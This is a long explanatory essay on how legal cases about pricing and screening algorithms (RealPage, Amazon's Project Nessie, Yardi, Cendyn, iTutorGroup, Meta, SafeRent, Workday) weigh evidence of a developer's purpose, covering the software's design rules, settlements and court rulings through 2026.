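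That explanation could be innocent. Suppose a building can rent 90 apartments at $2,000 or 93 at $1,900. The higher rent brings in $180,000 a month and the lower one $176,700, so the owner should refuse the cut whatever its rivals do. But a RealPage data scientist wrote that "the model really wants to reduce rent" and that the revenue protection restriction prevented it. If he was describing the program accurately, the restriction was stopping a cut that the calculation supported. An expert could switch off the restriction and see which rent the model then recommended.

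The hard floor can also trigger revenue protection. In May 2022 another landlord asked why AIRM was recommending rent increases when the building was likely to fall short of its leasing target. AIRM had calculated that no rent above the floor would meet the target, so it lowered the target. Because the floor came from competitors' leases, those leases also affected the leasing target.

**Sold-out mode** applies once a building has leased its target number of apartments, even if some are still empty. An earlier version raised the rent to 95% of the floor plan's own recent high. In 2022 RealPage changed the rule to go "straight to 100% of comps", meaning the highest rent among competitors. If the floor plan's recent high was $2,100 and the top competitor charged $2,400, the change would raise the recommendation from $1,995 to $2,400.

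This is some of the best design evidence in the complaint. It gives the old rule, the new rule and the year, and it shows RealPage replacing a building's own history with its competitors' rents. It doesn't give the reason for the change. If rents were rising quickly, engineers might have thought that a building's past rents were out of date. RealPage at least considered changing the new rule because it had caused volatility and significant increases, so the discussion of that proposal might show what the company had wanted from the rule.

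The **governor** compares the revenue expected from the day's best price with the previous day's. If revenue would go up, the program recommends the new price, sometimes capping the increase at 5%. If revenue would go down, it recommends the recent average instead. For example, if the recent average is $2,000, the program recommends $2,060 when that is the best price in a strengthening market, but stays at $2,000 when the best price in a weakening market is $1,940.

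A rule meant only to smooth out daily noise would treat the two cases alike. Still, the test is expected revenue, not the direction of the price change, so a cut predicted to raise revenue would go through. The later settlement instead defines the governor as a percentage limit on how far a recommendation can rise or fall. The two descriptions may cover different parts of one feature. A review of the source code, like the one in the Yardi case, could settle whether they do.

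Another rule works similarly, although the government discusses it separately. If many leases are due to end in the same month, the program raises the price of other leases that would end then. A renter might pay more for a 12-month lease than for one of 11 or 13 months. The program never lowers the price of a lease that would end when few others do. A senior manager at RealPage told a client that the feature would keep its property "in a position of pricing power".

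Any landlord has good reason to spread out its own vacancies. But RealPage strongly recommended an optional setting, called market seasonality, that also accounts for when competitors' leases will end. One of the country's largest landlords used it at 98% of its properties. The setting affects unit prices even when the manager overrides the floor-plan recommendation, so the acceptance figures don't capture its influence.

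### What connects the landlords

To connect RealPage's purpose to its customers, the government relies on testimony and messages from the landlords themselves.

Some of the evidence concerns what landlords knew. A revenue management director at Greystar testified that she understood her company and its competitors had agreed to share data with RealPage, which pooled it for use in both programs. An employee of Willow Bridge repeated the rising-tide slogan to explain how AIRM would amplify market trends. In 2021 an executive of another landlord said on an earnings call that it was better when competitors "all use revenue management".

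Landlords also contacted each other directly. In January 2018 Willow Bridge asked Greystar how it used auto-accept, and Greystar gave its standard daily and weekly limits. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about fifteen minutes sharing their plans for renewal increases and discounts in the group chat. The Willow Bridge representative then asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation? :)". The earlier messages show competitors telling one another what they intended to charge, even if the smiley suggests that the question was a joke.

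In Minnesota, a Greystar property manager told a counterpart at Cushman & Wakefield that another manager had declined to share everything because of price-fixing laws. The counterpart replied, "Price fixing laws huh? That's a new one!" and offered to keep sharing. Messages like these are serious evidence against the people who wrote them and perhaps against their employers. They are much weaker evidence of what RealPage's engineers were trying to build, because landlords could exchange such information without any software.

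The complaint quotes a potential client who told RealPage that using other subscribers' data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing". That person was an outsider giving a legal opinion, so a 2018 training deck for LRO users is better evidence of what RealPage knew. The deck explained that RealPage could not fill in the rents of competitors who also used LRO because "That could be considered price collusion". The government says that AIRM and YieldStar do exactly what RealPage said it could not do in LRO. RealPage could answer that those programs use competitors' leases without displaying them to the client.

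### RealPage's defence

RealPage settled with the department without a trial or any admission. The complaint contains many of the facts that RealPage would need for a defence.

The main argument against a conspiracy is that landlords made the final decision. They could reject a recommendation, change the auto-accept limits or turn the feature off, and at least half of their final prices differed from the recommendation by more than 1%. Their shared use of the software doesn't by itself prove an agreement. Several landlords also complained that the software was keeping their rents too high, which would be surprising if they were conspiring to raise them.

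RealPage could also argue that it built the software to raise each client's revenue. The elasticity curve does that, and so does spreading out lease expiries. The 2–7% advantage it promised was over competitors. On this account, the remarks about tides and unity were sales talk from people who did not write the code, and any alignment resulted from many landlords making similar calculations about the same market.

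Finally, the company could point to changes and limits that a firm trying to raise rents might not have chosen. It capped some increases at 5%. From late 2022 it told user groups not to discuss prices or other sensitive information, and it removed competitors' confidential data from parts of the software for some clients. The government argues that this last change shows RealPage could have done without such data all along. The warning to user groups came only after public reporting about the software, so it is poor evidence of what RealPage wanted earlier.

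The defence is strongest on whether the landlords agreed with one another and weakest on the guardrails, because a landlord's freedom to reject a recommendation doesn't explain why RealPage would write rules that favoured increases over cuts. The company would need to show that each rule served the landlord using it, and any evidence of that would probably be in its test results and change logs.

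### What the proposed judgment would change

On 24 November 2025 the Department of Justice and RealPage filed a proposed judgment. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains how the judgment's terms respond to the allegations.

| Alleged practice | What the proposed judgment requires |
|---|---|
| Using competitors' confidential data to calculate a rent | Stop, with limited exceptions |
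| Training models on competitors' current leases | Use only data at least 12 months old and not from leases still in effect |
| Hard floor and soft ceiling | Let landlords allow recommendations as far below the range as above it |
| Revenue protection | Stop reducing the target number of leases |
| Sold-out mode | Use only the building's own information |
| Governor | Apply equal limits to increases and decreases, at a percentage the landlord sets |
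| Auto-accept | Require each landlord to set its own limits |
| Making recommendations hard to reject | Remove the obstacles and offer no incentive to accept |

As an exception, if a building lacks two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. The existing models may account for differences between states but not between smaller areas. A monitor with power to inspect the code will serve for three years, possibly longer. The judgment would last seven years, though the government could end it after four.

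The section on product features has no provision specifically about lease-expiry pricing. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate those prices, but the program could apparently still raise prices for months when many leases expire without lowering them for months when few do.

The judgment's terms closely match the guardrails, which shows how seriously the government took the guardrails. The terms are not evidence that RealPage designed the guardrails to align rents, and the judgment expressly says that it is neither an admission nor evidence against any party. Equal limits on increases and cuts will change the recommendations whatever the old rule was meant to do, so the government could fix the feature without proving anyone's purpose.

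A court must find that the judgment is in the public interest before entering it. The judgment was still a proposal in February 2026, and it is unclear whether the court has entered it since. RealPage agreed to follow the terms in the meantime.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026) told the department that the settlement had the right goals but might not achieve them. Its first concern is that the ban on using confidential data to calculate rents does not cover data that a landlord itself collects about its competitors and enters into the software. A landlord could therefore gather its rivals' plans and let the program use them. The institute is right about that, but it also says that RealPage may train its models on such data, and the judgment prohibits that training.

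It also finds the term "Subject Property" ambiguous. On one reading, the software may use only the data of the owner whose building it is pricing. On another, every RealPage client's building is a subject property, so the software could keep using all their data. The institute thinks the first reading fits the agreement better but wants the Department of Justice to clarify the term. The department plainly intended the first reading, since it says recommendations will rely on the owner's own confidential data or on public information.

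RealPage could coordinate rents without confidential data, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If it recommended a 20% increase to every client in a city, each might feel safe raising rents by 10%, knowing its competitors had probably received similar advice. The scheme would fail if enough landlords preferred to undercut the others, and the judgment makes undercutting easier by removing the obstacles to rejecting a recommendation. But the American Antitrust Institute is right that common pricing rules can matter even when nobody shares data, and it asks the department to keep watching rents in the affected markets.

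### The renters' settlements and the states' claims

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of their combined case, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented apartments in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices.

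Several of the landlords have settled separately with governments. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). Willow Bridge reached a settlement in the federal government's case (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*), and Greystar settled with Kentucky (Law360, *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*). The District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

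RealPage still faces claims from states. In North Carolina, it argues that its settlement with the federal government leaves the states with nothing to litigate. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states have asked the court to reject that argument. The Tennessee judge has ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington state and the District of Columbia may seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not compensation for residents, because the renters' settlements bar those claims, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

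No court has found that RealPage built its software to align rents, or that landlords agreed to use it for that purpose. No court has decided whether renters paid more because of it, either. If the remaining state claims go to trial, a judge or jury may have to compare the documents with the code for the first time.

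## Pricing software at Amazon, Yardi and Las Vegas hotels

In *United States v. Topkins*, the simplest case about pricing software, the purpose of the code was clear. David Topkins sold posters through Amazon's marketplace. In 2013 he and some competing sellers agreed to coordinate the prices of certain posters, and he wrote code that made his company's pricing software follow the agreement. The US Department of Justice charged him with price-fixing, and in 2015 he agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine.

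Topkins's crime was the agreement, which he used code to carry out. In the cases against Amazon, the software company Yardi and a group of Las Vegas hotels, the claimants had no such agreement to start from. They had to use the software and some statements about it to show something illegal.

### How Project Nessie is said to have worked

The FTC's 2023 lawsuit against Amazon describes a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the agency alleges that Amazon began testing it in 2010 to see whether other online stores tracked Amazon's prices. Many did, using pricing software of their own. ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion* reports the FTC's claim that Amazon began using Nessie in 2014.

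GeekWire's *FTC vs. Amazon* reports the FTC's allegation that the algorithm picked products where it predicted other stores would follow a price increase. It then raised Amazon's price and kept it there if the others followed. If they didn't, it automatically restored the old price, according to PYMNTS.

An example with invented numbers shows why it would be valuable to predict whether other stores will follow a price increase. Suppose Amazon pays $16 for a book and sells 1,000 copies a week at $20, for a profit of $4,000. If it charges $22 and the other stores follow, it sells 950 copies and makes $5,700. If they stay at $20, it sells only 500 and makes $3,000. The increase is worth trying only if the chance that the others will follow is above about 37%. If an algorithm can find books for which the chance is 80%, raising their prices is a good bet, and returning quickly to $20 limits the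 loss when the prediction is wrong.

Amazon doesn't have to talk to another store in this example, so its conduct would be hard to call an agreement. The FTC instead alleges that Nessie was an "unfair method of competition", which section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits even when a firm acts alone.

### The dispute over Nessie's purpose

According to Courthouse News, the FTC claims that Nessie's "sole purpose" was to raise consumer prices by "manipulating other online stores into raising their prices". These are the words of the agency's lawyers, not an admission by Amazon, and they probably reflect the law as well as the evidence. In a 1984 case about petrol additives, a federal appeals court held that the FTC could not condemn pricing practices that firms had adopted independently unless there was some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack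 of a legitimate business reason. If Nessie's only purpose was to push up other stores' prices, both of those signs would be present.

Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle told reporters that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie, which Amazon stopped using several years ago. According to his statement, as reported by Fortune (2023) and Insurance Journal, the tool was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from producing unsustainably low prices.

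Price matching can keep prices low after a sale ends. Suppose a rival cuts a $30 toaster to $20 for a weekend, Amazon matches the price, and other stores match Amazon. When the sale ends, each store's software may keep the toaster at $20 because the others still charge $20. A tool that tried $30 again, and stayed there only if the others followed, would give all the stores a way back to the old price. PYMNTS mentions that Amazon used Nessie in such a "promotional spiral". If so, it may be too strong to call raising rivals' prices Nessie's "sole purpose", even if it was the main one.

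If Doyle is right, most of the Nessie price increases in Amazon's records should come soon after a fall in price and stop near the earlier level. If the FTC is right, many should start from a stable price at which Amazon was already making money. The FTC does allege that Amazon was already selling the products at a profit. That allegation is more useful than the line about the sole purpose because an economist can check it against cost and price data.

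The complaint also cites Amazon's estimate that Nessie added $334 million to its profits in 2018, including nearly $57 million from books and at least $10 million from each of twelve other product categories. The FTC puts the total for 2016 to 2018 at more than $1 billion. The accuracy of Amazon's estimate depends on how the company calculated what it would have earned without Nessie, and the estimate is better evidence of Nessie's effect than of its purpose. Still, Doyle spoke of "unusual outcomes", whereas gains that large in so many categories suggest that Amazon used Nessie routinely.

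Amazon also turned Nessie on and off. The FTC says it did so to avoid detection, pausing the algorithm "during periods of heightened outside scrutiny" and restarting it when Amazon thought nobody was watching, as Entrepreneur reports. If the pauses coincided with press or regulatory attention, they would show that Amazon expected people to dislike what Nessie did, but not that Amazon thought it was illegal, because a retailer may prefer to keep quiet about lawful price rises. The pauses may be more useful for measuring Nessie's effect, since an economist can compare the same products' prices with it on and off.

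### What the 2024 ruling decided

At the end of September 2024, Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed but dismissed some claims from the states that had joined it, according to Fortune (2024). He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he made no finding about why Amazon built Nessie.

The complaint also describes other algorithms, and the allegations about them are easy to confuse. One algorithm copies price increases and cuts that Amazon detects at other stores. *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that the complaint plausibly alleged that this algorithm was intended to avoid a "perfectly competitive" market in which rivals keep lowering prices. The judge held that its use could violate section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolisation. GeekWire quotes a passage in which the FTC says that Jeff Wilke, a former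 head of Amazon's consumer business, believed the algorithm had worked as he envisioned. Wilke's views are evidence about the copying algorithm, but much weaker evidence about Nessie, which raised prices first and waited for others to copy.

The trial was due to start in October 2026. The court has since moved it to 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*.

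### Yardi's advertisements as an invitation

Yardi sells Revenue IQ, formerly called RENTmaximizer, which recommends rents to landlords and competes with RealPage's programs. Renters have sued over it in federal and state court.

In the federal case, *Duffy v. Yardi*, renters in Washington state accused Yardi and ten landlords of fixing rents. Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the claim in December 2024 (*Order Denying Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). He relied heavily on the renters' allegations that Yardi had advertised the software as a way to charge more than a competitive market would allow, and that customers had publicly praised it for ending their worries about being underbid.

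Lasnik treated the alleged advertising as an invitation to join a common scheme, which landlords accepted by signing up. The idea comes from *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors complied. The Supreme Court held that this could be a conspiracy even if they had never discussed it together, because each knew that the others had received the invitation and that the plan needed their cooperation.

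On this theory, an advertisement can matter even if the product doesn't do what it claims, because the advertisement is part of how the agreement was made. Its relevance depends on what landlords understood when they read it. The renters needed evidence that each landlord was relying on its competitors to take part. A slogan about higher rents would not be enough, since a landlord can want higher rents without caring what other landlords do.

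The renters alleged that landlords gave Yardi confidential information knowing that Yardi would use it to price their competitors' apartments. Lasnik reasoned that no landlord would do this unless it expected its competitors to do the same. He also held that, if the renters proved that the landlords had agreed to this, the agreement would be illegal whatever its effects or the parties' intentions. But he warned that the defendants might still show that Yardi had advertised the software differently, that the landlords had supplied no confidential data, or that they had often ignored the recommendations.

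### What Yardi's source code showed

In the California case, *Mach v. Yardi*, Judge Michael Markman allowed the claim past its first challenge for much the same reasons as Lasnik. The parties then agreed to begin discovery by testing the allegation that Revenue IQ used one customer's pricing data to make recommendations to another, and Yardi gave the renters its source code.

Markman granted summary judgment to Yardi and two landlords on 6 October 2025. The order is attached to the Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025). Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the order as the first summary judgment ruling on a theory of algorithmic price-fixing.

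The renters had alleged a "give to get" deal, in which landlords provided their own confidential rents in return for recommendations based on everyone else's. Landlords did enter their own rents, but Yardi's expert examined the code and testified that Revenue IQ could not use them to recommend a price to another landlord. The judge found no evidence to the contrary.

Revenue IQ did use competitors' rents from other sources. A landlord typically chose three to five comparable properties for each type of apartment, and the program could draw on databases Yardi had compiled. Yardi's agents collected some of the rents in those databases by phoning landlords and pretending to be looking for an apartment. Markman accepted that these rents could be commercially sensitive. But he thought the calls were the opposite of the alleged deal, because the landlords had not agreed to give Yardi anything.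 A separate feature used nationwide trends to forecast how many apartments a building would have available in 30 days.

The renters also had Yardi's marketing, including the slogan "You manage your business, we manage your pricing." Markman noted that Yardi boasted in its marketing about boosting rents but never suggested that it used one customer's data to set prices for another. The marketing was therefore consistent with the code, which showed that the feature alleged in the complaint didn't exist. The slogan was still decent evidence that Yardi wanted landlords to hand over pricing decisions.

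The renters then argued instead that the source of the data didn't matter, because landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt a common algorithm for the purpose of "beating the market". Markman rejected this as well. Each landlord had a software licence with Yardi, but he found no evidence of an agreement among the landlords, and using the same software is not illegal by itself.

Yardi (2025) told customers that the ruling confirmed that its software "by design cannot" use one client's confidential prices for another. Markman found that the software cannot do this, but he did not decide why Yardi had built it that way, and did not need to. The limitation might reflect a policy of keeping customers' data apart, legal advice or just the way the product developed.

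### Where the federal Yardi case stands

The federal case continued after the California ruling. In March 2026 Lasnik dismissed the landlords from outside Washington because his court had no jurisdiction over them, but Yardi and the landlords with ties to the state remained defendants, according to Multifamily Dive. Yardi had meanwhile asked for summary judgment. *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the renters opposed the request and asked for more information about how Yardi's employees had allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents.

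In October 2026 the judge largely denied Yardi's request and let the renters seek evidence from the landlords. Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* says the ruling allows more factfinding before the court finally resolves the arguments. The ruling doesn't mean that Lasnik disagrees with Markman about the code.

Source code can show whether a program uses a competitor's data, but not what Yardi's staff told landlords on the phone or what landlords thought their competitors would do with the recommendations. Those conversations could still support the invitation theory. But if the code is the same as in California, the renters will have lost Lasnik's best reason for inferring an agreement, and they will need clearer evidence from the conversations.

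### A 90% acceptance rate in Las Vegas

Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued Cendyn, a software company, and several hotel operators on the Strip. Cendyn's main program, GuestRev, recommends room prices at least once a day. Hotels can run it on "autopilot", which sends its prices straight to their booking systems, and an employee needs special permission to override a recommendation. A related program, RevCaster, collects competitors' public prices. The guests alleged that Cendyn repeatedly advertised that hotels accepted GuestRev's recommendations 90% of the time.

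That figure is far higher than the acceptance rate RealPage recorded for its own software, but it is not strong evidence that the hotels had stopped setting their own prices. It was a marketing claim, and nobody had established how often these particular hotels followed the recommendations. More importantly, hotels that trusted the program would probably accept its recommendations at a high rate whether or not they had agreed on anything with each other.

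The guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. They also claimed that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn, taken together, had raised room prices. A trial judge dismissed both claims. The guests abandoned the first on appeal, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the second in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025).

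Judge Carlos Bea explained that the guests had to show how the contracts restrained competition for hotel rooms. The contracts required Cendyn to supply software and the hotels to pay for it. They did not stop a hotel from lowering its prices, buying other software or ignoring a recommendation, or reduce its incentive to compete. Bea compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what guests want. If the hotels all learn that gamblers like to sleep late, they may start charging for a late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

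The guests also argued that Cendyn had changed the hotels' strategy from filling rooms to making more profit from fewer guests. Bea answered that economists assume firms maximise profit. A design document stating this aim would therefore have made no difference to the claim.

The comparison with a research firm is imperfect because a research report leaves the hotel to choose a price, while GuestRev supplies one and can post it without anyone reviewing it. But the guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and they had given up the claim that the hotels had an agreement. Bea said that sharing confidential data might change the analysis, and he left open whether a hotel restrains trade by giving an outsider binding power over its prices.

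He did not accept that optional price recommendations are always legal. In 1960, the same court had upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that circulated a price list to its members. The dealers did not have to follow the list, but they had agreed to use it as a starting point. If the Las Vegas hotels had agreed to follow Cendyn's prices, the freedom to reject those prices would not have been a defence.

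The American Antitrust Institute asked the full appeals court to reconsider the panel's ruling, objecting to the requirement that guests link the contracts to a restraint in the market for rooms (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The court declined in December 2025 (Law360, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*). The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 20 April 2026 (Arcieri, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026), which left the ruling in place but did not endorse it.

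### What separates the outcomes

| Case | What the evidence or allegations describe | What the claim turns on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topkins* | An agreement, and code written to carry it out | Agreement | Guilty plea in 2015 |
| Amazon (Nessie) | A real feature whose purpose is in dispute | Largely purpose | Trial due in March 2027 |
| *Mach* | A data-sharing feature that the code did not contain | Data use and agreement | Judgment for Yardi in 2025 |
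| *Duffy* | Advertising that allegedly invited landlords to join a scheme | Agreement | Discovery continues |
| *Gibson* | Real features and a high advertised acceptance rate | Restraint of competition | Dismissal stands |

A more damaging document would have helped some of these claimants much more than others. Suppose the hotel guests had found an email in which a Cendyn engineer wrote, "We built this so hotels stop undercutting each other." The email would have been excellent evidence of the developer's purpose, but the claim the guests took to the appeals court would still have failed unless the contracts restrained trade, either in their terms or in how they operated. If Cendyn had sent the email to every hotel before the hotels signed, it might have saved the claim the guests abandoned, because it could have been an invitation like the cinema chain's letter.

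If the same sentence were in Amazon's files, it would bear directly on the main issue in the Nessie claim. Amazon acknowledges that it used the tool, and the FTC doesn't have to prove an agreement, so Amazon's reason for using it is one of the main issues still in dispute. In *Mach*, the renters would have responded to the email by searching the code again for a feature that could do what the engineer described. They would have found that the program used competitors' rents, but they would not have found the exchange of confidential data they had alleged.

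### How newer state laws change the proof

California's governor signed AB 325, a law on pricing algorithms, on the day Markman ruled for Yardi. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and amends the Cartwright Act, the state antitrust law at issue in *Mach*. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. The data need not be confidential. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing somebody to adopt the price it recommends.

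Revenue IQ would probably meet this definition when it uses comparable properties, so proof that it never uses another customer's confidential data would no longer be a complete defense. Renters would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. AB 325 makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. It does not relax the test at summary judgment, where the renters in *Mach* lost.

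The rule on coercion could make other documents important to a claimant: the vendor's instructions to its sales staff, its contract terms and its records of what happened when customers rejected a price. These show how the vendor treated its customers, which may be easier to prove than what it hoped would happen to the market. The law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether repeated phone calls from an adviser amount to coercion.

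New York has gone further for housing and banned landlords from using such software to set rents. Under such a ban, a renter would mainly have to show what the software does and that the landlord used it, and the vendor's purpose would matter much less. But in September 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked the law at RealPage's request. The judge thought the company "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law regulates speech protected by the First Amendment, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that the state's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider.

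## Discrimination cases, where few documents state a purpose

Discrimination cases about algorithms rarely feature a document that states a discriminatory purpose. Most companies probably don't want to discriminate, and any that do have good reason not to write it down. RealPage and Yardi could openly tell landlords that their software would raise rents, because landlords wanted higher rents, but nobody sells hiring software by promising that it will reject older people. The useful records in discrimination cases show which inputs the engineers chose, what the company knew about unequal results, and what tasks its customers gave the tool.

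A developer can know that its system produces unequal results without intending them. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have known that the law would keep many women out of the best posts. The Court upheld it because a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts often apply the same distinction to employers accused of disparate treatment. A test report showing that a program rejects more women therefore helps to prove purpose but is not enough on its own. In a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require intent, the same report could be the main evidence.

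### An age limit in the code

The most explicit alleged rule comes from *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company programmed its recruitment software to screen out women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older (Claims Journal, 2023). The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants.

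Finding the rule did not require an internal document. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the software rejected a woman over 55 who had given her real date of birth. She applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. An expert might test pricing software the same way, by changing one input and comparing the results.

If the allegation is right, the code is also strong evidence of purpose, because it is hard to write an age limit by accident. A design note might add the reason, such as students preferring younger teachers, but that reason would not excuse the limit.

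With such a plain rule, a trial might have been mostly about whether the company's remote workers were employees. The federal age discrimination law protects employees and people applying to be employees, but not independent contractors. When the EEOC announced the settlement, it argued that remote workers are employees if the company closely controls how they do their jobs. The case settled without a decision on that question or on the allegation about the code.

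### Three parts of Facebook's advertising system

The cases against Facebook over housing advertisements involve choices by advertisers and engineers, and the output of a trained model. In 2016 two ProPublica reporters bought a housing advertisement and used Facebook's menus to exclude people with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Civil rights groups sued, and Facebook settled with them in 2019. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta, alleging discrimination in three parts of the system, and announced a settlement the same day.

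Facebook's **targeting options** let advertisers choose who could see an advertisement. They are almost as explicit as an age limit, since somebody at Facebook had to name each category and put it in a menu. But the company could say it had built the menu for sellers of films or hair products, and that if anyone intended to keep Black people from seeing an advertisement for a flat, it was the landlord who ticked the box. That argument weakened once reporters had shown Facebook what the menu allowed.

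Facebook's look-alike tool started with a list of people the advertiser supplied, such as its existing tenants, and found other users who resembled them. If most of the tenants were white, the tool might find mostly white users even if the landlord never mentioned race. The Justice Department alleged that the algorithm could consider protected traits. After the 2019 settlement, Facebook offered housing advertisers a version that did not use age or sex directly. Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this version in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* and found that its audiences could be almost as skewed as the original tool's.

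The delivery system decided which eligible users saw an advertisement, partly by predicting who would respond. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements with identical targeting. Those for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male in the most extreme case, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. No landlord or employer had asked for this, and a reader could not have predicted it in any detail from an engineer's note to "maximise relevance". The system had learned the skew, and the best evidence of it came from experiments.

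Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and agreed to stop using the look-alike tool for housing. It also had to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people eligible to see it. If women are half of the eligible users but 58% of the viewers, the difference is 8 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep this difference within 10% for sex on 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements, and within 10% for estimated race or ethnicity on 81% of them. Compliance with these targets depends only on results, and no court decided whether Facebook had meant to discriminate.

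### The colleges behind a lender's score

According to the Massachusetts attorney general, the student lender Earnest used an underwriting model that took account of the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, which is the share of the college's recent borrowers who default on their federal student loans within about three years. Any lender might want to use this rate, but it meant that two applicants with the same income and credit history could get different scores because borrowers from their colleges had defaulted at different rates.

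The attorney general alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white ones to be refused or offered worse terms, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such results. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to set up a written system for governing its models, including fair-lending tests.

The model's list of inputs would prove that Earnest used the default rate, but it would be weak evidence of purpose, since a lender has an obvious reason to care about defaults. A record of what happened after someone measured the unequal results would be more useful. If Earnest had run the tests and kept the input, a court could have asked why, but without tests there was less evidence to find.

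The attorney general also described a more explicit rule, which automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. A single model can contain both a cut-off that someone wrote deliberately and a statistical input whose effect nobody checked, so evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other.

### A score sold as a prediction of tenancy

In *Louis v. SafeRent*, the vendor's harmless description of its product still mattered. SafeRent sold landlords a score meant to predict how well an applicant would perform as a tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, sued in Massachusetts in 2022 after a landlord turned her down. She and the other plaintiffs alleged that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, but ignored vouchers, and that it disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used vouchers.

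A voucher usually pays most of the rent directly to the landlord. If the rent is $1,600 and the voucher covers $1,200, the landlord's main risk is that the tenant won't pay the remaining $400, so a score that treats her as owing $1,600 measures the wrong risk. SafeRent's sales claim gave the plaintiffs a standard for judging the product. A company that defends unequal results by saying its score predicts tenancy can expect to be asked whether it does and why it leaves out the voucher payment.

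Judge Angel Kelley let the fair housing claims proceed in 2023, rejecting SafeRent's argument that the law did not apply to it because it wasn't a landlord. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing, and without anyone having to prove that it wanted to exclude voucher holders. The court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million and agreed that for five years it would not score voucher holders unless an independent body had validated the score.

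### How Workday described its tools

*Mobley v. Workday* depends more heavily on a vendor's own words. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers, so he had to show that employment discrimination law applied to a software company.

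That law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she refused to treat Workday as an "employment agency" because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting candidates or moving them forward.

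Workday's marketing supported that conclusion. The complaint quoted the company's website, where Workday told employers that its software could speed up hiring by automatically advancing candidates or "dispositioning" them, a recruiter's word for giving an application its final status. Mobley also alleged that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection email at 1:50 a.m., when a human reviewer was unlikely to be at work, suggesting that the software had rejected him.

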